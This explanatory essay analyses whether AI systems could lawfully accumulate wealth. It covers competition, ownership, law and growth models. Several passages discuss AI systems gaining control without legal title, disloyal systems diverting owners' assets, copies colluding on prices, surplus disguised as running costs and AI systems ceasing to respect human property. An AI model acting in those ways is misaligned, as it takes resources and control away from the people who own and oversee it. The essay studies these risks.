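# Economic Limits on the Wealth AI Systems Could Lawfully Accumulate

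## The question and the four arguments for a limit

Companies already sell work done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as software, translations and answers to customers' complaints, and the money goes to the firms that run the systems. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how far that would remain true if AI systems came to do most of the work that people do now, and in particular about whether the systems could lawfully grow rich in their own right by earning, saving and investing. Some argue that ordinary market and legal forces would keep the systems' wealth close to zero. Others, mostly writers on the risks of AI, reply that those forces work only as long as AI systems do what their owners want, the law stays as it is and people remain the customers. Spending determines much of what an economy produces, so the answer affects how much say people would keep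 over how farms, power stations and factories are used.

Suppose an AI system keeps the books of several small firms, which pay $100,000 a year for the work. Its compute (the chips, power and data-centre capacity it runs on) costs $90,000, leaving $10,000. At present, the company that operates the system keeps that money. Suppose instead that the $10,000 stayed in an account the system controlled, and another $10,000 was added the next year. The question is who would get the money and whether it could accumulate.

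### What it takes to accumulate

Income is what someone receives over a period. Profit is what remains of a seller's income after costs, which is $10,000 in this example. Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If the operator could clear $3,000 by setting the same system to translation, any profit above $3,000 is enough to keep it at bookkeeping, so the other $7,000 is economic rent. The fee for "renting" someone else's chips is compute hire, a cost to whoever pays it, not economic rent. Wealth is the value of everything someone holds at a given moment, minus debts, which makes it a stock, while income, profit and economic rent are flows.

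One identity, true by definition for a person, a firm or an AI system, connects them:

change in wealth = earnings kept + return on existing wealth − spending

The change in a system's wealth from one year to the next is W(t+1) − W(t) = E(t) + r·W(t) − S(t), where W is wealth, E is earnings kept, r is the rate of return and S is spending. Earnings kept are pay minus running costs and whatever an owner or a tax authority takes. If the bookkeeping system kept its $10,000 every year, earned 5% on its savings and spent nothing, it would hold about $664,000 after thirty years, of which only $300,000 would have come from work. A system that starts with nothing and has no earnings stays at nothing. But a system endowed with $1 million would double its wealth about every fourteen years at 5%, even with no earnings, so an argument about pay alone does not settle the question.

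### Four reasons to expect a limit

According to the competition argument, the $10,000 does not last. Anyone who sees an AI bookkeeper earn a surplus can start another copy, and people keep adding copies until the price of bookkeeping falls to the cost of the compute. Pay then settles at an AI subsistence wage, which just covers running costs and leaves the AI nothing to keep. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a related mechanism for pay in general: when an essential input is scarce and investment cannot quickly add to it, each additional worker contributes less, and pay falls towards the bare cost of sustaining the worker. The strength of the competition effect depends on how many sellers there are. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models how AI profits might pay for a universal basic income. In that model, economic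 rents are larger when a small group of firms controls most advanced systems and smaller under intense price competition.

Under the human-ownership argument, a surplus may exist, but it goes to the people who own the chips, data centres and models, directly or through companies. They receive both the earnings and the return on past earnings, so the AI system's own terms in the identity are zero. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think that the capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to owners of assets, may rise greatly after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says there is a good chance that the returns will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology, though it calls the destination of the gains a hard economic question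 that depends on several markets at once. The human-ownership argument is broadly compatible with the competition argument, because the money an AI bookkeeper loses to competition goes either to customers as lower prices or to the owners of scarce chips as compute hire.

The law treats an AI system as property. Only a legal person, meaning any entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue, can have an account in its own name. W is therefore zero for an AI system, and it stays at zero with a 5% return. Legislatures can change this, and some lawyers doubt that the present position is safe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that current law would probably trap humans and AGIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by acting against the other whatever the other does.

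One argument for a limit is that AI systems depend on human customers for revenue. All income starts with somebody's purchase, and a chain of purchases between firms normally ends in final demand, where someone buys a thing for its own sake. If people lose their wages and stop buying, AI systems that sell to them stop earning, and a data centre without paying users yields no return. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that, if AI replaces human labour, redistribution through measures such as a wealth tax and a basic income would have to sustain demand for what AI produces. The argument fails to the extent that AI systems can earn their income in a closed AI-to-AI market, where no human is the end customer.

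None of the four arguments relies on the last term of the identity. A human household has to buy food out of its income, whereas an AI system's upkeep is already counted in its running costs. The system could therefore save everything it managed to keep, and in this one respect it would accumulate wealth faster than a person with the same net pay.

### Title and control

Title is the legally recognised right to an asset and its income. Control is the practical power to decide what happens to the asset. Different people often hold the two. Savers, for example, hold title to shares in a fund, while a manager decides what the fund buys.

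*AIs as Economic Agents*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes an imagined society in which AI systems cannot own property, including companies or shares in them. Anyone there can still set up a company or charity with two friends as officers, obtain some AI systems and tell them to do good as they see fit. As an example, the essay says such a body might turn into a parallel world government. AI systems could then control substantial wealth while every register correctly showed that they owned none.

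The legal argument and the human-ownership argument concern who legally owns assets. They also limit what AI systems control only if the systems are loyal, meaning that they use assets as the owners intend even when nobody is watching. The arguments from competition and dependence on customers rely less on loyalty, because they limit how much money there is to control. A disloyal manager can divert little from a firm that earns no surplus, at least out of profit.

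### Level and share

A limit could apply to the level of AI systems' wealth, meaning the absolute amount they hold, or to their share, meaning their fraction of all wealth. The difference matters in a growing economy because AI systems' holdings could keep growing even if their share were capped.

Suppose total wealth is 1,000 units and AI systems hold 10 of them, or 1%. If the economy and its wealth grow a hundredfold and the AI share stays at 1%, AI systems will hold 1,000 units, as much as the entire economy contained at the start. A stable share therefore does not mean that AI holdings stay small. If AI holdings instead stayed at 10 units, their share would fall to 0.01%. The share rises only if AI wealth grows faster than everyone else's.

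Which limit matters depends on what the money could buy. Land is fixed in supply and goes to the highest bidder, so how much a buyer can get depends on its wealth relative to other bidders. A constant 1% share of wealth therefore buys about as much land after the economy grows as before. The price of a data centre, a lobbying campaign or a weapon need not rise with the size of the economy, so for these the absolute amount of wealth matters.

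The arguments also differ in whether they limit the level of AI wealth or its share of the total. Competition would limit the level if it drove earnings to zero, but even a margin of 1% of revenue would let AI wealth pass any fixed level in an economy that grew enough. Dependence on human customers is closer to a limit on share, because human spending can grow a hundredfold and AI revenue along with it. The legal bar keeps the wealth AI systems hold legal title to at zero by either measure, but it does not limit the wealth they control.

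### Where the dispute began

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its present form. It describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without AI systems seizing power or plotting together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, describes the usual AI catastrophe as a rapid seizure of control by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, institutions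 have less reason to serve people. Losses of influence in one domain also spread to others, because economic power brings political influence and political influence shapes markets. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could end up unable to command resources, perhaps not even enough to keep itself alive.

Their economic section starts with US consumer spending, which makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour, which has made up around 60% for over a century. People both produce and consume, and their wages finance what they buy. If AI replaces human labour, the labour share falls towards zero and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households lose their main means of buying. Meanwhile, firms hand decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI systems, because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to those that do not.

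Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes, depending on whether only people's share of resources falls or its absolute level falls too. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, possibly better off than now, while AI systems command a growing share of resources and make a growing proportion of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford even necessities.

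However, losing wages does not by itself transfer property to anyone else, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AI systems would come to own things. They remark that some "may even effectively own themselves", citing a 2016 blog post by Scott Alexander. They list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among possible remedies, but expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also grant that people might continue to benefit from growth by owning capital.

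Tom Davidson, who has also worked on the risk of coups carried out with AI, took up this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he labelled very rough. He asked why AI systems would own capital at all. If human labour earns nothing and AI systems draw no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the human fraction stays where it was. Even if AI systems do earn wages, he added, competition may push those wages down to subsistence, and if they stay higher, governments can tax them at more than 50%. He also could not see competition forcing owners to give their capital away, because a person can let AI systems make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still own the proceeds.

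The tax fallback is weaker than the rest. A 50% tax on its pay would slow the bookkeeping system's accumulation without capping it, leaving about $332,000 after thirty years instead of $664,000. One reader also objected that machines could be about as hard to tax as corporations, because they could blur the line between consumption, trade, employment and investment.

Davidson did offer two ways to fill the gap. AI systems might get property rights and wages, which would give them legal ownership. Or imperfectly aligned systems might make more and more decisions on people's behalf while failing to represent their interests, which would give them control without ownership. He doubted that all humans would lose economic power, but he expected it to concentrate heavily among the small fraction who owned the capital.

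Kulveit, replying under the post, denied that the thesis requires AI to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Property rights in Britain or America feel permanent, he wrote, but they depend on a state that enforces them, and people without wages would rely on that state more heavily. He added that somebody can collect income in name only. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in those duties and could spend the proceeds, but he no longer has either power. Another reader answered that kings did not lose this power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. This is a fair objection to the idea that control slips away unnoticed, but the king's title still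 outlasted his control by centuries.

Another of the paper's authors replied that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, when the main danger is that losses in one domain lead to losses in the next. Davidson answered that the same feedback could just as well keep things good if they start out good. Neither side had a model or data to show which way the feedback would run.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit asks anyone who models the period after AGI to answer the question "in your model, do AIs own capital?" He leaves open whether people would own AI systems like ordinary capital or more like slaves, or whether the systems would own themselves. If AI systems own capital and have their own goals, he argues, their spending should probably count as consumption, and economists can no longer assume that every final customer is human.

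## Economic theory on whether competition leaves AI systems anything to save

The right to own capital is worth little to an AI system that never earns enough to buy any. If competition pushed AI wages down to subsistence, as Davidson suggested in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people's income from capital would far exceed anything AI systems earned. He calls this Malthusian, after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until most people earn barely enough to live on. Davidson expects low AI wages because people can make more compute quickly. AI systems could multiply as fast as someone could supply the chips, while human populations take decades to grow.

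### How copying lowers pay

Pay starts to fall when an AI system's surplus leads someone to start another copy. The copy does the same work equally well, so it has to charge less to win customers, and the original must match that price or lose the work. Once pay has reached the AI subsistence wage, nobody gains by adding another copy.

Suppose one running copy of a bookkeeping system costs $1.00 an hour in computing rental, and customers spend a total of $5,000 an hour on bookkeeping, whatever the price. With 1,000 copies running, each earns $5.00 an hour. If people add copies, more copies share the same $5,000.

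| Instances at work | Price per hour | Surplus per instance | Surplus of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $4,000 |
| 2,500 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $2,500 |
| 4,000 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $1,000 |
| 5,000 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

At 5,000 instances, customers get five times as much bookkeeping for the same total spending, suppliers of compute take in $5,000 an hour instead of $1,000, and the instances have nothing left to save. Each new instance gains by entering as long as the price is above $1.00, even though each entry reduces the group's total surplus. A single owner of all the copies would have had no reason to run more than 1,000.

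Skilled people can earn more than subsistence partly because nobody can copy them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which firms employ both people and AI systems, and measure pay in units of what one AI copy costs to run. In one example, six human coders who could each get 0.25 elsewhere earn 1.49, because buyers want more than six coders can produce. AI earns no such premium, because firms can add AI copies without limit at a cost of 1 each. In a larger example, the arrival of AI with roughly average human abilities also shrinks human premiums, cutting specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90. But the model only illustrates the competition argument and does not test it, because Imas and colleagues assume that every active firm breaks even and that no newcomer could enter at a profit.

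A commenter under Davidson's post asked why it mattered whether AI wages were at subsistence. By the same reasoning, the commenter wrote, monkeys would have nothing to fear from human domination of the economy, because humans would multiply until they too lived at subsistence. Davidson answered that AI systems without savings cannot spend on things of their own, so the economy would build chips only to the extent that they served people, whereas no part of the human economy produces for monkeys. This is a reasonable answer about who directs spending, but the comparison still applies to physical resources, since a million AI instances use the same amount of electricity whether or not they have savings.

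### What the running cost includes

Copying software costs almost nothing, which makes it tempting to conclude that AI work will eventually cost nothing too. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, rejects that reasoning because every copy still needs chips. Zhu treats an AI agent as a technology that turns compute into work, so that under competition

price of an hour of AI work = k × r

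where k is the chip time it takes to do an hour's worth of work and r is the hourly price of compute hire. Zhu sets r at $2 for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and k at one chip-hour for a leading model and 0.05 for a small one. An hour of work then costs $2.00 or 10 cents. The figures come from 2024 and 2025, and Zhu offers them only as an illustration. The same formula caps human pay: a person who gets through twice as much as the leading model in an hour cannot charge more than $4.00 for work that the model can also do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds a related long-run tendency for wages to approach the opportunity cost of compute, meaning what the compute would earn in its best alternative use.

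The AI subsistence wage is therefore a market price, and it can be high. Suppose the 1,000 bookkeepers earn $5.00 an hour and there are no spare chips to run another. The price of bookkeeping stays at $5.00. But as long as compute hire costs less than that, anyone who wants to run a bookkeeper can outbid the current operators for their chips, so compute hire rises to $5.00 and the instances again have nothing left. If $1.00 an hour would be enough to keep the chips in use, the other $4.00 is economic rent for their owner. If chips were plentiful, competition would instead lower the price of bookkeeping to the running cost.

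### Who gets the surplus when AI labour is plentiful

High chip prices encourage companies to make more chips. As supply grows, the economic rent moves to whichever inputs chip makers and data centres still cannot get enough of. Zhu lists chip factories, electricity, water and land among the limits on compute. Scarce data can also earn rent. If one hospital has the only records from which an AI system could learn how patients respond to a drug, making a thousand more copies of the system does not create a second set of records, and the hospital can charge for access.

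Epoch AI explains the mechanism with a standard production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. With land included, it is

Y = A · L^a · K^b · T^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital that people can build, and T is land, which stands for anything essential that investment cannot increase. Because AGI can do people's work, each copy counts as extra labour. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while technology and land stay the same, output grows only n^(1−c)-fold, and pay per worker is multiplied by n^(−c).

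If c is 0.1, for example, and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold and pay per worker halves. Landowners receive a fraction c of output, so they collect about 500 times as much for the same land. Total pay for labour also grows about 500-fold, but a thousand times as many workers share it, and AI workers at subsistence spend their share on running costs. Pay can then fall until it only covers the energy an AI system needs, which Epoch AI thinks could be far less than a human needs.

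Different inputs could be scarce at different times. Soon after AGI arrives, factories and railways may be scarce, because the world's compute doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous job. In the long run, Epoch AI expects land and energy to matter most. In the meantime, better technology could keep human wages high for many years, until innovation approaches physical limits. The essay's rough guess is that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Even if technology did keep wages high, AI systems might not have savings, because operators would bid up the price of renting compute for as long as chips were scarce.

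Expensive land can also hurt people who own other assets. Duvenaud compares people in the future to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city where humans do all the important business. Some humans speak up for the monkeys, but companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even monkeys with index funds have to sell and then cannot afford to stay. He grants that the analogy is complicated. The tax is important because a monkey that owned its patch outright and owed no tax on it would gain from every higher bid.

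Scarcity enriches whoever owns the scarce input, including an AI system if it came to own land or chips. Competition among workers does not take this income away. Models of economic growth can be used to study how quickly it could compound.

### Small margins on a large volume

Pay may also settle slightly above running cost. Suppose bookkeeping sells for $1.02 an hour, an instance costs $1.00 an hour to run, and a million instances work all 8,760 hours of the year. At 2 cents an hour, their 8.76 billion hours of work would earn about $175 million above running cost. Ten million instances with the same margin would earn about $1.75 billion. Competition limits the margin on each hour, but the total also depends on how many hours customers buy.

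The $175 million is one-fiftieth of the $8.76 billion spent on compute hire. That fits Davidson's expectation that income from capital would dominate, but his claim is about shares of income and doesn't limit how much AI systems could earn. What the money could do also depends on who holds it. A million instances with separate accounts would have $175 each, while a single AI system that controlled all the accounts could pay for a large lobbying campaign every year.

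AI systems could also save money before the price falls. A thousand instances that earn $5.00 an hour for three months clear about $8.8 million. Later competition stops them from adding to this sum by working but does not reduce it.

A surplus can also be recorded as a cost, because consumption and investment are hard to tell apart, the same problem that could make machines hard to tax. If an instance needs $1.00 of compute for bookkeeping and hires another 20 cents' worth for its own projects, its accounts show a running cost of $1.20 and nothing saved. Davidson granted that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer, even if they received no wages. Strong competition would discourage this, because a rival that hires only the compute the job needs can charge $1.00.

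### Why some corporations keep growing

Another reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the subsistence argument would also show that "Corporations can never grow because they'll spend all their revenue on expenses". Yet some corporations earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages. These may include returns to scale, which let a larger firm produce more cheaply, or network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably not be exactly at the limit, any more than human wages have been throughout history, but thought they might be pretty close.

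The comparison shows that profits can survive competition, but not that workers receive them. A search company can make large profits for decades while paying its cleaners the going rate, because rivals can hire cleaners too but cannot copy the company's users and data. An AI bookkeeper in a profitable firm is in the same position as the cleaners if other firms can run the same model. To keep the surplus, it would have to own the firm or have something of its own that rivals could not copy. The objection therefore weakens the claim that AI-run companies would stay poor more than it weakens the claim about AI wages.

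The same commenter added that in the Malthusian limit people would not keep more money than AI systems either. This is right about wages, since people who compete with cheap copies lose their surplus too, but people start with nearly all the property.

One reply in the discussion suggested that AI systems inside a successful new company could copy themselves quickly to make the most of an early advantage. A reader answered that people with AI assistants and the same access could expand just as fast. That seems right if the assistants are loyal.

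### Whether copies compete freely

An AI system's pay falls to its running cost only if copies are interchangeable, newcomers can enter the market, sellers do not collude, and nobody has a lasting secret or reputation. More advanced AI would make workers more interchangeable, but it would probably make entry harder and collusion easier. It could make lasting secrets and reputations either more or less common.

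Human workers differ from one another, and Imas and colleagues show that this can raise their pay. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores, which a single weak skill pulls down sharply. A firm of coders alone has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers has 5, and the coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 even though they are no better at coding. Copies of one model, by contrast, share the same strengths and weaknesses. Long service with one customer might make an instance distinctive, but its operator could copy that instance too, including its memory. An AI system would have something scarce to sell if it could refuse to be copied.

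Free entry is less certain, because starting another copy of a model is much easier than building a rival model. In an essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI, Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. Epoch AI infers that AI has increasing returns to scale. Doubling the compute can double output by running twice as many copies, and any gain from training a better model adds to that.

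A developer also has to recover the cost of training. If it spends $876 million on a model and sells 8.76 billion hours of its work, it needs 10 cents an hour above running cost to break even. At a price of $1.00 it would never recover the money, and companies would have less reason to train the next model. Zhu accordingly treats payment for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as a markup on the cost of compute. Actual AI prices are harder to interpret because a price above running cost may reflect training costs instead of profit. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone with enough chips can run copies, which puts downward pressure on the markup.

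Better coordination between AI systems could raise another barrier. Imas and colleagues give each worker a coordination score, and in their numerical example output per worker peaks at a firm size of

best size = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

At 0.75, the score of the human coders, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.97, the best size is about 57, and above 1, larger firms always produce more per worker. In a large enough market, production then concentrates in one giant AI firm. That firm still breaks even in the model because Imas and colleagues assume that no rival could profitably enter. In practice, a newcomer would need a comparable AI model and an enormous number of chips to match the giant's costs, and until it had them, the giant could charge more than it spends.

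Collusion would pay well in the bookkeeping market, where 1,000 instances share a surplus of $4,000 an hour and 5,000 share nothing. Copies of one model have identical weights and, as Imas and colleagues point out, can pass their complete working state to one another and pursue a common objective. They might settle on a price without communicating, because identical systems with the same information are likely to make similar decisions. Present systems often coordinate badly, and Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. But keeping a price high takes much less coordination than writing software together, so these failures are weak evidence that AI sellers would compete. Experiments in which AI agents set prices are more direct evidence. An agreement among the copies would still break down if outsiders could run an equally good model and undercut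 them.

An AI bookkeeper that discovers a faster method earns a surplus until its rivals find it too. Better AI should shorten that period, because rival systems can search for the method themselves. Better AI should also speed up the discovery of new methods, and a system that always stayed a month ahead could turn a series of short-lived surpluses into a steady income.

Reputation is harder to copy than technique. Customers who cannot check the work of a more capable system may pay extra for one with a long record of clean audits, which a new model cannot build quickly. But the record usually attaches to the company whose name is on the service. If the company switches to a cheaper model and keeps its customers, it still collects the extra payment, and the system that earned the reputation receives none of it.

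## Growth models on who ends up owning the capital

An AI system that kept even a short-lived surplus could invest it, and the returns could eventually exceed its pay. Economists study this kind of compounding with growth models, which are equations for how output, wages and capital (machines, buildings, chips and other things people make to produce more) develop over decades. Several of these models imply that almost all income would go to capital after AGI. Concluding that people would receive this income also requires assuming that they own the capital, which economists usually build into the model.

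### When compute can do any job

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of work people do. In his model, the economy's supply of one kind of work is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more and more of it. Restrepo's examples include energy production and logistics. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. If compute grows without limit, AI systems eventually take on all the bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

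Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose job would take c units of compute to replace earns A · c. People who do supplementary work that AI systems leave alone earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

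Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human workers. If data centres hold 100 units, labour receives half of all income. With 900 units in data centres, labour receives a tenth, and with 99,900, a thousandth. The labour share, the fraction of income paid for human work, approaches zero as compute grows, even though total wages stay the same.

That limit may be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform at most about 10^21 operations a second, that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, and that computers could reach 10^54 in the long run. If an AI system needed as much computation as a brain, matching eight billion people would take about 80,000 times today's computing capacity, even at the lower estimate for the brain.

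Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. People could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce there as they always had, so employers outside would have to offer at least as much to draw them out. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI firms also want. Restrepo answers in a footnote that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This claim about ownership is an assumption that the equations neither support nor contradict.

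He writes that most income would go to the owners of compute, and he discusses sharing that income through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. But the model doesn't include owners, saving or inheritance, and compute grows at a rate set outside the model. The labour share would fall to zero in the same way whether pension funds or AI systems owned the data centres.

### One household that owns everything

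Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. Their production function is

Y = A · [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of task i that people and machines complete, and Φ describes the number of tasks at each level of difficulty. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so a task that only people can do limits how much the other tasks can add to output.

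Labour stays scarce, and well paid, as long as

K / L > F / (1 − F)

where K is capital, L is labour and F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Once automation passes that point, output is simply A · (K + L), and a unit of labour earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. With ten times as much capital as labour, the point comes when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In one of the paper's examples with that ratio, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Rising wages during the early years of automation would therefore be poor evidence that wages were safe.

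Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
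| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. Investment raises wages because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, while automation lowers them. With the paper's settings, and a supply of tasks that never runs out, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. If the model also includes an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the scarce input limits how much capital is worth building.

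The ownership assumption comes at the start of the model. Korinek and Suh describe a "representative household", an imaginary household that stands for everyone and holds all the labour and all the capital. It decides how much to consume and invests the rest:

change in capital = Y − δK − C

where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year and C is consumption. When wages collapse in the AGI scenarios, this household still gets richer, because it gains more as an owner than it loses as a worker. Economists often use a single household to study total output and average wages, and for that it works well. But it cannot show whether people would keep the capital, since the model contains nobody else who could get it.

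### The dispute over how easily capital replaces labour

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, do ask who would own the capital, although they consider only human owners. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Piketty's argument only works if capital keeps earning well as it piles up. The essay makes the point in words, but a standard textbook equation expresses it:

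capital income / labour income = b · (K / L)^((s−1)/s)

where b is a constant and s measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose capital receives a third of all income and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If s is 0.5, the capital share falls to about 5%. If s is 2, it rises to about 61%.

Piketty thinks s has been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel think it has been below 1, because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good replacement for labour in the United States. They also note that growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady. If capital could already produce without workers, better technology would have made it accumulate faster, and growth would have kept speeding up. Piketty's evidence is that capital was unusually scarce in Britain and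 France in the middle of the twentieth century, yet its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses in a study that leaves out housing and adjusts for wear and prices.

They seem to have the stronger historical argument, but those estimates are of limited use for predicting the future because they all come from economies in which people had to operate the machines. Trammell and Patel expect s to rise above 1 once robots and AI systems no longer need people, and many others agree. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the labour share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation if automation goes far enough. The essay compares this to the fact that people who aren't Italian collectively earn more than Italians. Whether automation would go that far is still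 disputed, and in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario it never does.

A high capital share also overstates what owners can accumulate, because equipment wears out. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists how fast this happens as a separate issue. If $100 of chips earns $30 a year and $25 of the chips wear out, the owner has only $5 to spend or reinvest after replacing them, although the accounts show capital earning $30.

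Trammell and Patel then work out which people would gain. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The gap would then widen as long as some people saved more than others or earned more on their savings. Large investors can already buy into private companies that small savers cannot. Without redistribution, they expect nearly everything to end up with those who start richest, save most, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving.

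At present, new entrepreneurs regularly overtake old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Their conclusion about people depends on the assumption that these entrepreneurs will be owned. By their account, an AI system with no wish to spend would be an ideal saver, and they remark that AI agents may find it easier than people to commit to a policy. If such a system could hold title, it would, by their reasoning, be among the heirs.

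### An economy in which AI systems keep what they earn

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, allow for that possibility. Their production function is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking, and AI is the work of AI software. Physical capital needs instructions, which can come from people or from software. Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI (TAI) as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Once it exists, software can give all the instructions, and because anyone who controls the software can copy it onto whatever hardware is available, hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income that goes to physical capital then tends to 1. The shares for human work and for AI software both tend to zero.

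They also include a number, here called z, for the fraction of physical capital that belongs to outsiders. It can stand for foreign investors or for AI systems, since the income is lost to people at home in either case. Before tax, people's income from capital is

(1 − z) · r · K

where r is the return on a unit of capital. Restrepo's model has no such number, and in Korinek and Suh's it is zero by construction.

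For most of the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that AI companies with human owners collect the proceeds of AI work. In a scenario they call a dual human–TAI economy, the AI systems administer the proceeds themselves, perhaps because competition pushes managers to give them that authority. The AI systems respect human property, and both people and AI systems build up capital. Growiec and colleagues expect people's share of capital to tend to zero.

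Growiec and colleagues expect this but do not derive it, because the paper has no equation for how z changes. They reason that human work becomes a vanishing part of all thinking work. That would explain why wages become unimportant, but not why people would own a smaller share of the capital. Someone who owned a data centre could rent it to AI systems and earn the same r as any other owner. People fall behind in this scenario because Growiec and colleagues describe a relatively stagnant human economy, in which people work their own machines and use AI only as a tool. Meanwhile, the AI economy booms, and AI systems may reinvest their income in more compute and robots.

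The missing equation is simple to write. If AI holdings grow at a rate g and human holdings at a rate h, then

AI wealth / human wealth = starting ratio · e^((g − h)t)

after t years. Any lasting gap in favour of AI eventually brings z close to 1, and with no gap z stays where it began.

Davidson's fallback of taxing AI wages would achieve little in this economy, because AI software's share of income becomes negligible. A government that wanted to hold z down would have to tax capital. People might remain comfortable for a long time in the dual economy, since their side of it still grows, though slowly. But Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies could come into conflict over land, energy or minerals, and that AI systems might then stop respecting human property.

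### How long it would take AI wealth to catch up

Suppose AI systems own one thousandth as much as people do. Both earn 8% a year, people spend 3% of their wealth each year, and AI systems spend nothing. Human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 8%, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each year. The time to parity is ln(1000) / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 245 years. Other combinations give very different answers:

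| AI return | AI spending | Human return | Human spending | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 8% | 3% | Never |
| 8% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 245 |
| 18% | 3% | 8% | 3% | 76 |
| 18% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 59 |

A percentage point of extra saving helps as much as a percentage point of extra return. But AI systems can't spend less than nothing, so their advantage from saving more than people is at most the 3% that people spend, while an advantage in returns has no such limit. If AI systems began with a millionth of human wealth instead of a thousandth, each of these times would only double.

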